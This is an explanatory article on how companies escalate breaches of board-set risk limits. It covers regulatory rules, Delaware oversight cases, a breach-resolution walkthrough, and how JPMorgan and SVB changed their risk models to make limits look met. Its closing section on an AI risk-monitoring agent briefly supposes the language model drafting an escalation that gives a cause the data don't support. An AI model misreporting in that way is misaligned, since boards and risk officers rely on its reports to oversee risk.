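A missing figure can even be evidence of trouble. A surge of missed payments might overwhelm the system that records them, and a branch with bad numbers has a reason to send them late. Suppose the lender is in breach in 5% of months, and its data fail in 20% of those months but in only 2% of the others. Over 1,000 months, there would be 10 with both a breach and a data failure, and 19 with a data failure alone. When the data fail, the chance of a breach is 10 in 29, or about 34%, compared with 5% across all months. These numbers are invented, but a missing figure is evidence of a breach whenever data fail more often in months with a breach than in months without one.

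The lender can't call a board meeting every time a file is late, so it needs to know how long it can rely on an old reading. One simple rule is to divide the gap between the last reading and the 4.0% ceiling by the fastest monthly rise the lender thinks plausible. If that rise is 0.4 points, a reading of 2.0% lasts (4.0 − 2.0) ÷ 0.4 = 5 months, and a reading of 3.4% lasts a month and a half. During that time, the risk owner and the data team can work on the fault, perhaps with a hand count of a few hundred loans. After that, the lender can no longer rule out a tolerance breach, and the board should decide whether to keep lending without a current reading.

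This reasoning applies when a company has lost sight of a risk. Some risks, such as damage to a company's reputation, never had a natural numerical measure, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wants firms to measure them through qualitative assessment. A structured judgement made last week counts as a reading of such a risk. The FSB also gives a practical reason to measure risks, which is that a firm with measurable limits is less likely to exceed its capacity unknowingly when markets change.

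### Matters for the board at any status

Some decisions belong to the board even when every indicator is green. The clearest example is a request to change a limit the board has set. If the rate is 2.4% and the head of lending wants to raise the ceiling to 5.0% to make room for a new product, the request won't trigger an alert, but it would change how much risk the board has agreed to accept. This applies only to the board's own limits, not to the operating limits that managers set beneath them.

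A planned decision can also cause a breach. Suppose the lender has 100,000 loans, of which 2,400 are late, and it wants to buy another company's 20,000 loans, of which 2,800 are late. On the day the purchase goes through, it will have 5,200 late loans out of 120,000, or 4.3%. The indicator will stay green until that day and then turn red, so the directors should decide whether to accept a risk above the ceiling when they consider the purchase. The Financial Stability Board asks boards to assess risk appetite when they discuss mergers and acquisitions.

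Repeated and overdue breaches can also escape notice. If management promised to get the rate below 3.0% by June and it is still 3.3% in September, the breach's status has not changed, so a system that reports only changes will not report it. The board needs to know about the missed date. Four small breaches in a year, each lasting a week, may mean that the limit is wrong or that nobody takes it seriously, but a report on any one of them would not show the pattern.

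An aggregate breach, like the lender's 4.2%, goes to the board even if every unit is within its own limits.

A suspected breach of the law should also go to the board, whatever the indicator shows. For example, the late-loan rate might be a comfortable 2.0% because staff have been changing customers' payment dates without telling them. The company's appetite for late loans doesn't affect whether that is legal, and the board has no power to accept a breach of the law as a risk.

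American bank regulators make a related distinction between findings that must go to the board and those that need not. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026. When examiners find an actual violation of banking law, however small, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct and report to its board. A weakness below that standard gets only informal feedback and need not reach the board. On the day the agencies issued the rule, the OCC also proposed a separate one on violations of law, according to OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), so the treatment of violations may change.

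Finally, people may disagree about which status applies. Under the OCC's standards for large banks, the risk function should tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases where the function and the chief executive assess a risk differently. Otherwise, a chief executive could keep a breach from the directors by insisting it was only an early warning.

### What the published rules require

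The OCC's standards (2023) are the most detailed of the published texts on breaches. The OCC expects a bank to have procedures for identifying breaches and sorting them by how severely they affect the bank, and protocols for when and how to inform the board, the managers of the business line, the risk function, internal audit and the OCC. The bank must also describe in writing how it has resolved or will resolve the breach. The risk function reports to the board or its risk committee at least quarterly, and more often if the risks are large or volatile.

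The OCC leaves each bank to write its own protocol for which breaches must reach the board and within how many days, and examiners can then ask whether the bank followed it. But the OCC does expect limits to prompt management and the board to reduce risk before the bank's earnings, liquidity or capital are in danger, which in effect means setting those limits some way below the bank's risk capacity.

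These standards are guidelines, worded mostly as "should", but the OCC can take action against a bank that falls short of them. They apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion, though in December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, the number of organisations covered would fall from 31 to five. KPMG (2026) reports an expected fall from 38 institutions to eight. The counts may differ because one banking group can own several covered banks.

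The $50 billion threshold was still in the OCC guidelines in August 2026, and the OCC had listed no final rule on the subject by 13 November. For now, a bank with $200 billion in assets should still follow the standards. If the proposal is adopted, the guidelines would no longer apply to that bank unless the OCC used its power to cover smaller banks that it considers complex or risky. The bank could still keep all its escalation procedures as its own policy.

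The August 2026 text of the American standards already omits reputation risk, which the 2023 text included among the risks that a bank's framework should cover. A bank whose board has set a threshold for reputation risk can keep that threshold, and the Financial Stability Board's principles still include reputation.

The Financial Stability Board takes a similar approach to the OCC's. It asks the chief executive to set a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious limit breaches and unexpected material exposures. It also asks the chief financial officer to alert the chief executive and, if appropriate, the board to breaches that would endanger the firm's financial condition. "Serious", "material" and "if appropriate" all call for judgement, often by the people who will have to explain the breach. A company can reduce their temptation to play it down by defining these terms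 in advance. The lender might define "serious" as anything above 4.0%, or anything that will pass 4.0% before the next board meeting.

Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-6.6.18* (2018), a paragraph of the country's banking rulebook, a bank's framework should outline what happens when the bank breaches a stated limit, including escalation, notification of the board and disciplinary action for excessive risk-taking. The OCC also wants consequences that reflect how large, frequent and repeated the breaches are. Discipline helps enforce limits, but it can backfire. If the head of lending loses a bonus whenever the rate passes 3.0%, the company will probably see fewer reported breaches and more disputes about which loans count as late. It is safer to penalise people for taking unauthorised risks or reporting late than for a rise in an indicator.

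Australia has the firmest deadlines, although most are for notifying the regulator. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, and its prudential standards are binding. Under APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019), an institution needs a board-approved appetite statement and has to notify APRA when it becomes aware of a significant breach of its risk management framework. According to *APRA CPS 220 Risk Management*, a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, the statement has to give a maximum level for each material risk and a process for acting on a breach, and the institution has to send APRA any material revision within ten business days of board approval. An Australian board therefore can't raise a maximum level after a breach without telling APRA.

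A separate standard, CPS 230, applies tolerance to disruption of critical operations. Boards approve tolerance levels for how long a service may be down, how much data the company may lose, and what minimum service it must maintain. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) defines critical operations as those whose disruption beyond tolerance would materially harm customers or the institution's role in the financial system. An institution has 24 hours to notify APRA of a disruption beyond tolerance and 72 hours for other material incidents, according to *APRA CPS 230 Overview* by the software company Drata. A pension fund has ten business days to notify APRA of a significant breach of its risk framework, according to RegAlert's *SPS 220 Risk Management*.

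If a bank's payment system fails on a Saturday and goes beyond tolerance that evening, management has 24 hours to notify APRA. The directors may not meet until Tuesday, because most boards give more than a day's notice for a meeting. The board therefore makes its decisions beforehand, by approving the tolerance and reviewing the results of testing, as the Business Continuity Institute's *Approaching Operational Risk Management in the Era of APRA CPS 230* describes. During the failure, someone at the bank should at least phone the chair before APRA does.

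Boards of public bodies often have less power than company boards. The Orange Book, the British government's guidance on risk for departments and other public bodies, applies on a "comply or explain" basis, and under it the board should settle how much risk the organisation will take in its main areas. A companion note on risk appetite separates the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate from the higher level at which it is willing to operate, which is close to the distinction between appetite and ceiling used here. But the board of a government department mostly advises. Ministers decide policy, and a senior official called the accounting officer answers to Parliament for the money. In a department, "the board must decide" may therefore mean that the board advises and a minister or the accounting officer decides.

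The UN system's guidelines reverse part of the table. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination suggests, as an example, that an organisation might send a breach of risk tolerance to the risk committee and a breach of risk appetite to senior management or the governing body. An appetite breach can therefore go higher than a tolerance breach, which is odd because the same guidelines describe tolerance as the outer boundary of what the organisation will risk.

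The example makes more sense if tolerance means a threshold on one indicator and appetite means the organisation's overall position. A committee would then deal with a country office that exceeds its limit for late supplier payments, while the governing body would deal with the organisation taking on more risk than its strategy allows. The guidelines also let the escalation route vary with the kind of risk, so a breach of a financial limit may be treated more strictly than one in an area where the organisation has a high appetite. Organisations don't all assign the same statuses to the same decision-makers, so software that a vendor has set up for one organisation's policy could send another's breaches to the wrong people.

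### When someone else may act for the board

A board that meets quarterly can't decide something within a week unless it calls a special meeting, votes in writing or has already delegated the decision. Company law generally allows all three. Delaware's corporation statute, for example, lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws. It also lets directors act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. The OCC accepts approval of a bank's risk appetite statement by either the board or its risk committee, and it wants the framework to include the board's delegations to management committees and executives.

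You can't tell from a committee's name whether it has any of these powers. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination describes a public-private partnership whose board approves the risk appetite statement and every change to it. The partnership's audit and finance committee is responsible, by delegation, for overseeing and monitoring risk management. If a breach went to that committee, its members could question management closely, but nothing in the description indicates that they could approve a higher limit. A company that sends its tolerance breaches to such a committee can have them discussed there but won't get a decision.

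A useful delegation therefore has limits. The lender's board could authorise its risk committee to allow a rate of up to 4.5% for up to ninety days and reserve anything higher or longer for itself. If the committee can't meet within two days, its chair and the chief executive could act together, provided the full board reviews their decision at its next meeting. The chief executive shouldn't hold this power alone, because whoever has been running the business that caused the breach will find it easy to believe the breach is temporary.

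In an emergency, waiting can do more damage than the breach. The UN guidelines allow an organisation to delegate authority in advance to exceed its risk appetite temporarily in a crisis where delay could threaten the lives of its staff or the people it serves. Suppose an aid agency normally uses only transport firms it has vetted, but a flood cuts off a town and the only person with a working lorry is a stranger. A country director with this authority could hire the lorry to deliver food and accept that some of it may disappear. Afterwards, the agency would record the time, the reasons and the people involved, as the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination advises for every escalation.

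This kind of delegation lets someone take more risk than the board has agreed to. Most emergency powers in business instead let someone stop an activity, and boards can grant these powers more freely because the usual cost of stopping is lost income. That is only a rule of thumb. If the aid agency suspended deliveries to avoid theft, its reported risk would fall, but people could starve.

### What directors owe once they have seen a warning

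The rules above apply to regulated firms or public bodies, but directors of ordinary companies also have a legal duty of oversight. This duty is best developed in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders of those companies can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in this duty, but they seldom win.

The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders blamed the directors for not preventing them. The judge approved a modest settlement because the claim was weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has an adequate system for bringing information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors can be liable if they fail to set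 up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

For years, courts dismissed nearly all such claims at an early stage, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people and forced it to recall all its products. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results over several years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. The company answered that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court held that this did not show any effort by the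 board itself to monitor the most important risk in the business. It was ruling on the shareholders' allegations, before any trial.

Under the status table, food safety at Blue Bell was not measurable by the board, and the directors allegedly took the lack of reports as good news. A company can avoid that mistake by deciding which risks could destroy it and requiring a report on each at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to report.

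Once a warning arrives, the second kind of liability becomes more relevant. In a 2019 case about Clovis Oncology, a company with a promising lung cancer drug, the directors did have a reporting system. The complaint alleged that the reports showed managers counting unconfirmed results, contrary to the clinical trial's rules, and that the directors did nothing. The court let that claim proceed too. A dashboard therefore doesn't protect directors who ignore it, and it leaves a dated record of what they saw.

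A board can meet its legal duty even if its response fails. In 2023 a Delaware court dismissed claims that McDonald's directors had ignored sexual harassment at the company. It found that they had seen warning signs but had responded by hiring consultants, revising policies and introducing training. In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, the court had held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, at least within their own areas, which includes reporting serious warnings upwards. A chief risk officer who knowingly keeps a tolerance breach from the board may therefore face a claim too.

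Delaware courts are far more forgiving about ordinary business risk. In 2009, the court dismissed a claim by Citigroup shareholders that its directors had ignored clear signs of trouble in the mortgage market. It reasoned that the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for misjudging how risky an investment is. The lender's 4.2% mostly reflects this kind of risk. If its directors study the figures and allow 4.5% for a quarter, they are unlikely to be liable under *Caremark* even if the loans go bad. Their position would be much weaker if the same report showed that the rate had risen because staff were lending illegally to people who could not repay, and the directors did nothing about it.

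Directors of American banks have a further reason for care because the new definition of "unsafe or unsound" practices in the 2026 rule does not cover individuals, as Mondaq points out. Regulators must now show actual or likely material financial harm, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, before they can use that label against a bank. For directors, the test is still the older one of conduct contrary to prudent operation that creates an abnormal risk of loss.

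## What it takes to resolve a breach

When the lender's late-loan rate reaches 4.2%, somebody has to check the figure, the board has to decide what to do, and somebody has to find out afterwards whether the decision worked. No published standard lays out the whole sequence. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination covers much of it, and the table fills the gaps from ordinary practice. A company would write its own version into its risk policy.

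| Step | What it takes in | What it produces | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the reading | The alert, the raw data, the indicator's definition | A confirmed figure, or proof of an error | Risk function |
| Contain | A confirmed or probable breach | A temporary order, with an expiry date, that stops the exposure growing | Chief executive |
| Notify | The figure and the containment order | A dated notice to the board and anyone else entitled to one | Chief risk officer |
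| Find the cause | Detailed data and interviews | An explanation that accounts for the size of the excess | Risk owner, after a check by the risk function |
| Choose a response | The cause, the options and a forecast for each | A decision with a target and a deadline | Board or its delegate |
| Carry it out | The decision | Completed actions, with evidence | Risk owner |
| Verify | New readings, on the old definition | An opinion on whether the risk has fallen | Risk function |
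| Close | That opinion | An end to the breach, or a return to the choice of response | Board or its delegate |
| Record | Everything above | A file that a stranger could follow | Risk function |

### One breach, from alert to closure

Suppose the alert arrives on 1 June, when 4,200 of the lender's 100,000 loans are late. An analyst recounts the late loans from the payment records and looks for ordinary mistakes, such as a bank holiday that made several hundred punctual payments look late. The recount gives 4,200 again. This step needs a deadline, perhaps the end of the day, after which everyone treats the figure as correct, because otherwise people can easily put off a decision by saying they are still checking the data.

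That afternoon, the chief executive pauses lending to new borrowers for two weeks. Software could also impose the pause if the company had authorised this in advance. The UN guidelines call suspending an activity a last resort, and even a short pause sends customers to competitors. The pause also leaves the rate at 4.2%, so the breach is still open. People stop worrying about a breach once somebody has acted on it, but the two-week limit forces the board to take up the question.

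The chief risk officer then notifies the directors. The UN guidelines suggest that the report explain the nature of the breach, its possible impact and the actions already under way. It should also list what is still unknown. Outsiders may also have a right to be told. Some of the UN's donors require a report when a risk passes a certain level, and a lender's funding agreement could contain a similar clause.

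The analyst next looks for the cause. The head of lending blames the economy, but, as in the earlier example, neither lending unit's late rate has moved. New borrowers' share of loans has risen from 20% to 40%. Moving 20% of loans from a group with a 2.6% late rate to one with a 6.6% rate adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, the entire rise from 3.4% to 4.2%. If the shift had explained only 0.3 points, the analyst would have had to keep looking. The analyst should also ask why the mix changed. Here, the analyst finds that sales staff earn a bonus for each new customer.

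At the current late rates, the company gets back to 4.0% when new borrowers make up 35% of loans, and to its 3.0% appetite limit only when they make up 10%. The directors decide to stop lending to new borrowers until their share falls to 30%, which should bring the rate down to 3.8%. If those borrowers pay off 2,500 loans a month and the number of other loans stays the same, this will take almost six months. The board therefore permits a rate of up to 4.5% until the end of November, and it also ends the bonus.

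The risk owner, here the head of lending, has to carry this out and show that it happened. An email telling staff to stop is weak evidence compared with a system setting that rejects new borrowers and a log of rejected applications.

Verification is hard because a good response can make the indicator worse at first. Suppose that in the first month 2,500 new borrowers pay off their loans on time, and the same 4,200 loans remain late. The rate rises to 4,200 ÷ 97,500, or 4.3%, although nobody else has missed a payment. The forecast should have included this rise so that the directors don't abandon a plan that is working.

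The opposite mistake is to accept a fall that isn't real. If staff give 500 late borrowers a new payment date, and the lender stops counting them as late, a late-payment rate of 4.2% becomes 3.7% even though the same people owe the same money. The risk function should therefore use the definition of "late" in force on 1 June. The risk function should also verify the result, rather than the head of lending, who would be checking their own work.

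The board's risk committee, if it has the authority, might close the breach once the rate has been below 4.0% at two month-ends. The rate would still be above the 3.0% appetite limit, so the chief executive would take over under the ordinary rules for that status. If the rate is still 4.2% at the end of November, the permission expires and the board has to choose again.

The final record should include the options the board rejected and why. The UN guidelines also call for a record of the root cause of every breach. When the rate next passes 4.0%, the directors can then see whether they are about to try something that has already failed.

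### Changing the risk or changing the verdict

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination lists five things to consider after a breach: reviewing the risk assessment, raising the limit, taking corrective action, eliminating the root cause and suspending the activity. The list is sensible, but it mixes responses that change how much risk the organisation carries, such as corrective action, with raising the limit, which only reclassifies the existing risk. The review could lead to either kind of response.

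The next table separates the responses by asking two questions that people tend to treat as one.

| Response | Example at the lender | Does the exposure fall? | Does the reported rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the exposure | Lend less to new borrowers | Yes, over months | Yes, perhaps after rising first |
| Transfer it by sale | Sell late loans to a debt collector | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Transfer it by insurance | Insure against borrowers' defaults | Yes, if the insurer pays | No |
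| Add controls | Verify applicants' incomes | Yes, on future loans | Slowly |
| Stop the activity | Leave the new-borrower market | Yes, as loans run off | Eventually |
| Accept the risk for a time | Allow 4.5% until November | No | No |
| Raise the limit | Move the ceiling to 4.5% | No | No, but the status improves |
| Revise the measurement | Count loans as late after 45 days, not 30 | No | Yes, at once |

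The last row, a revised measurement, deserves the most suspicion. Directors can still see the 4.2% after an acceptance or a higher limit, but a revised measurement replaces it with a lower number, and the dashboard then looks the same as if the risk itself had fallen.

Responses that change the risk can mislead too. The lender could cut its late-loan rate from 4.2% to just under 4.0% in an afternoon by selling 209 of its late loans. The buyer would bear any further losses on those loans, but 40% of the remaining loans would still be to new borrowers, and more of them would soon fall behind. Insurance has the opposite problem. It might remove most of the potential loss without changing the late-loan rate. The board would then have good reason to accept a higher rate, provided it trusted the insurer.

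Accepting a risk is a legitimate decision and often the right one. If every way of reducing the exposure costs more than the likely loss, a company should accept it for a while. It should record the highest level permitted, the reason, the person responsible and the end date. The dashboard should keep showing a breach, with a note such as "accepted up to 4.5% until 30 November", because if it turns green, the next reader will assume the rate has come down.

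### When a higher limit or a new measurement is justified

The UN guidelines allow a higher limit as a one-off exception or a general increase, but not as a way to avoid acting. That motive is hard to prove, so it's easier to ask what has changed since the board set the limit.

Suppose the lender's funder agrees to tolerate a late-loan rate of 8.0% instead of 6.0%. The signed amendment proves that the lender's capacity has risen, so the board might reasonably raise its ceiling as well. It has no such reason if the only new fact is that the rate has passed 4.0%. Directors can usefully ask whether they would have approved the same increase at their January review, before the breach. A paper written in January in favour of 4.5% is much better evidence than one written in the week of the breach.

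The board should also check that the new ceiling leaves time to respond. A response takes five months, and the rate can rise by one percentage point in that time, so the lender needs at least that much room between its ceiling and its capacity. With capacity at 6.0%, the ceiling can be no higher than 5.0%. If it were 5.5%, the rate could exceed capacity before the response was complete.

Revising a measurement is justified when the measurement was wrong. The easiest case is an error that anyone can reproduce. If the bank holiday did make 300 punctual payments look late, the true rate is 3.9% and there was never a breach. Correcting the figure takes no judgement, so the risk function can do it and tell the board.

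Even honest corrections can create a bias, however, if the lender looks for errors only after an alarm. Suppose its data errors push the rate up by 0.3 points as often as they push it down. In one month the true rate is 3.9% but the reading is 4.2%, so staff search for a mistake, find it and cancel the alarm. In another month the true rate is 4.2%, but nobody searches because the reading is 3.9%. After a few years, all the errors the lender has corrected are real, but every one of them made the risk look too high. The remedy is to check the data on a fixed schedule, including in months when the indicator is green.

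A new assumption or model needs more evidence than a corrected error, because its value usually depends on a forecast. People outside the unit in breach should test it against past outcomes and check how much the result changes when the assumption changes slightly. The company can run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, using the worse reading to set the status during that time.

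The limit may also need to change when the measurement does. If counting from 45 days instead of 30 lowers the rate by 15%, a ceiling of 4.0% under the old definition corresponds to 3.4% under the new one. A lender that adopts the new definition but keeps the 4.0% ceiling has in effect raised it, which should require the board's approval like any other increase.

### JPMorgan's new model, January 2012

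JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Their positions became so large that other traders called one member of the team the London Whale. The main public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the majority and minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The report drew on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents, according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*.

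JPMorgan limited the unit's *value-at-risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank used a 95% level, so a VaR of $95 million means the day's loss should stay below that amount on 19 days out of 20.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2012 | The CIO's VaR passes its $95 million limit and takes the whole bank past its own limit of $125 million |
| 23 January | Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approve a temporary bankwide limit of $140 million, to expire on 31 January |
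| 30 January | The bank's Model Review Group approves a new VaR model for the credit portfolio, and the CIO's reading for 27 January falls from $132 million to $66 million |
| 13 April | JPMorgan reports an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter |
| 10 May | JPMorgan withdraws the new model and restates that average as $129 million |
| End of 2012 | Losses on the portfolio reach about $6.2 billion |

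The executives who raised the limit knew from the request that a new model would soon cut the CIO's VaR by about 44%. The bank raised the limit for eight days and then changed the model, but neither step reduced the positions. The unit's limit stayed at $95 million while its measured VaR halved, which was equivalent to a limit of about $190 million under the old model. The net size of the credit portfolio grew from about $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

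The CIO had a reasonable case for a new model, which it had been working on since 2011. Its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. But JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the new model's designer had never built a VaR model before, and that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average. If a rate moves from 100 to 104, the correct answer is 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet would have given 4 ÷ 204, or 2.0%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

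A longer test would probably have exposed a mistake of that size. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 3 days in 60. If the VaR is half what it should be, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about 12 days. The task force found that the bank had done only limited testing of this kind. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the CIO, and that this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

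The chief executive and the chief risk officer approved the higher limit, and a review group outside the trading unit approved the model, so all the required approvals were in place. The case is good evidence that a revised measurement can be wrong even with every required approval. It also shows that a breach can end in the official figures while the underlying exposure is growing.

It doesn't show that the model caused the losses. The traders' positions did that, and the old model might not have stopped them. Even under the old model, VaR described one ordinary bad day. The final loss was about 65 times the unit's limit, and it built up over months. The CIO also breached its various limits and warning levels more than 330 times from January to April 2012, so people had plenty of other reasons to intervene. One was a separate risk gauge that projected in February that the bank could lose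 $6.3 billion, as ABI notes in its summary. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". It came close to the actual loss, perhaps partly by luck, since the traders kept adding to their positions after February. Still, when one measure says $66 million and another says $6.3 billion, someone should explain the difference before relying on the smaller number. (They cover different periods and degrees of severity, which accounts for some of the gap.)

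### Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption, April 2022

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. Its deposits grew from $103 billion in 2020 to $191 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB put much of the money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which had little risk of default but would lose market value if interest rates rose.

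SVB measured that danger partly by its *economic value of equity* (EVE), the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. It estimated how far EVE would fall if interest rates jumped. *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, by bankregblog, describes SVB's limits as set out in a court filing by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over the failed bank. For a rise of one percentage point, the inner limit was a fall of 8% and the outer limit 10%. For two points, they were 16% and 20%.

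The result depends heavily on how long depositors leave their money in the bank. A simplified bank with $100 of bonds and $90 of deposits has $10 of equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about 4% of their value, or $4. But the bank also gains, because it keeps paying little for its deposits while other funding becomes more expensive, and the longer depositors stay, the larger this gain is.

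| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Fall in equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4.00 | $0.90 | 31% |
| 2.5 years | $4.00 | $2.25 | 17.5% |
| 3.6 years | $4.00 | $3.24 | 7.6% |

*Duration* here is roughly the percentage change in value when rates move by one point. By changing its assumption from 2.5 years to 3.6, this bank goes from well above a 10% limit to just below an 8% one while owning the same bonds. If its customers leave early, the first row is correct.

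SVB made a change of this type in April 2022, when it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits. This lowered the measured risk without removing any risk from the bank's balance sheet. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure traces breaches of the bank's long-term interest-rate limits back to 2017, on and off. Another part of the review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, includes a chart from the bank's own papers that shows EVE over its limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022.

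The following details are allegations the FDIC made as a party to a lawsuit, in a filing quoted by bankregblog. Members of the asset and liability committee, a group of managers, discussed changing the deposit assumptions in 2021, and the bank hired a consultant to advise on them. In January 2022 the board's risk committee received a report that proposed mitigating the risk by "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling". A presentation to the managers' committee on 24 May recorded the change, from 5.5 years to 12. The FDIC says that the chief financial officer insisted on the change and that neither committee objected. Under the bank's policy, the treasurer was supposed to propose a way to get back within the limits, subject to approval by other managers and the finance committee.

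SVB's evidence was a deposit study based on the consultant's work and its own analysis, which the Federal Reserve considered poor support. Net growth in a single year accounted for nearly half of the deposits at the end of 2021, so the bank had little history to suggest that they would stay for many years. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which gives customers a reason to move their money. SVB hadn't tested its model against past results and had no adequate independent group to challenge the assumptions. Its chief risk officer left in the same month as the change, and the search for a successor took until December.

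SVB's full board may not have known that the bank had breached its limit on economic value of equity (EVE). The Federal Reserve found that the risk committee had heard about the breaches, but found no evidence that the whole board had. The board's risk appetite statement covered only the effect of falling interest rates on the bank's income over the following year, and the bank's policy had no rules for reporting prolonged breaches. SVB had a limit, a measurement and a committee that heard about the breaches, but the breach remained open for years because nobody was required to bring it to a decision.

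SVB began removing its hedges, contracts that would have offset some of the losses from rising rates, in March 2022 and finished in July. As rates rose, the bank soon breached its EVE limits again. In November the Federal Reserve told SVB that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable, because they had predicted higher interest income while actual income was falling.

By then the bank had done something similar with *liquidity*, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Its own stress test showed a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion at the end of August 2022. In October, managers changed two sets of assumptions, which lowered the amount required by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why, but concluded that a bank should restore compliance by improving its actual position. SVB did take some steps to do that, including borrowing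 more. Managers had also called the 30-day shortfall "operational", and supervisors accepted that description, although the bank was apparently breaking a liquidity regulation.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Around 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* recounts that the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. The FDIC first estimated the loss to its deposit insurance fund at $20 billion, then at $16.1 billion. Banking Dive later reported an estimate of $23 billion.

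A trust acting for SVB's former parent company later sued the FDIC to recover $1.71 billion that the parent had on deposit at the bank. On 28 August 2026, after a 12-day trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC. *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports her finding that the chief financial officer, the treasurer and others had negligently taken excessive interest-rate and liquidity risks, with the board's encouragement. Rising rates had caused at least $4.52 billion of losses on the bank's investments. She rejected the argument that the decisions were protected as business judgements. According to Octus, she also put the extra damage linked to the July hedge removals at about $636 million.

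SVB's former chief financial officer testified that the bank had received satisfactory ratings from its regulators, acted to reduce its risks and taken expert advice (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). Supervisors did rate SVB's handling of market risk satisfactory throughout, and the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions an internal report from late 2021 that had already noted the EVE breach. But a day earlier, the same witness had acknowledged that SVB took sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*).

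The new assumption didn't cause the collapse on its own. SVB had bought most of the bonds before April 2022, its customers were unusually concentrated in one industry, and it was badly prepared to borrow in an emergency. The old assumption might not have saved the bank either, since managers had already tolerated EVE breaches for years when the model showed them plainly. But SVB's policy required a plan to reduce the risk, and the bank instead changed the assumption on thin evidence and then removed its remaining hedges. A valid plan would have had to change the bank's bonds, hedges or deposits.

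## What an AI risk-monitoring agent does and where it errs

At JPMorgan and SVB, people produced and interpreted the measurements. An AI risk-monitoring agent can do much of that work. Part of it is arithmetic that software has done for decades. The rest requires judgement, which usually comes from a *language model*, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text and can summarise a document or answer questions about it. Arithmetic and judgement go wrong in different ways, so a single accuracy figure for the whole agent is little help in deciding which parts to check.

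### One night's work

Suppose the consumer lender runs an agent every night.

| Step | At the lender | What does the work | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Fetch loan and payment records | Fixed rule | One branch's file is missing |
| Compute indicators | Divide late loans by all loans | Fixed rule | The formula uses an old definition of "late" |
| Read text | Go through complaints and incident reports | Language model | A serious report looks routine |
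| Forecast | Estimate the late-loan rate in three months | Statistical model | The economy stops resembling the past |
| Assign a status | Compare the rate with the ceiling, and grade incidents | Fixed rule for rates, language model for incidents | Nobody updated the ceiling; an incident gets the wrong grade |
| Draft the escalation | Write to the chief risk officer | Language model | The draft gives a cause that the data don't support |
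| Log the work | Save inputs, outputs and software versions | Fixed rule | The log omits the data behind a conclusion |

A line of code will correctly determine every time whether 4.2% is above 4.0%. If the status is still wrong, the fault is in the data, the definition or the threshold. That fault will produce the same error every night, and an analyst can find it by redoing the calculation.

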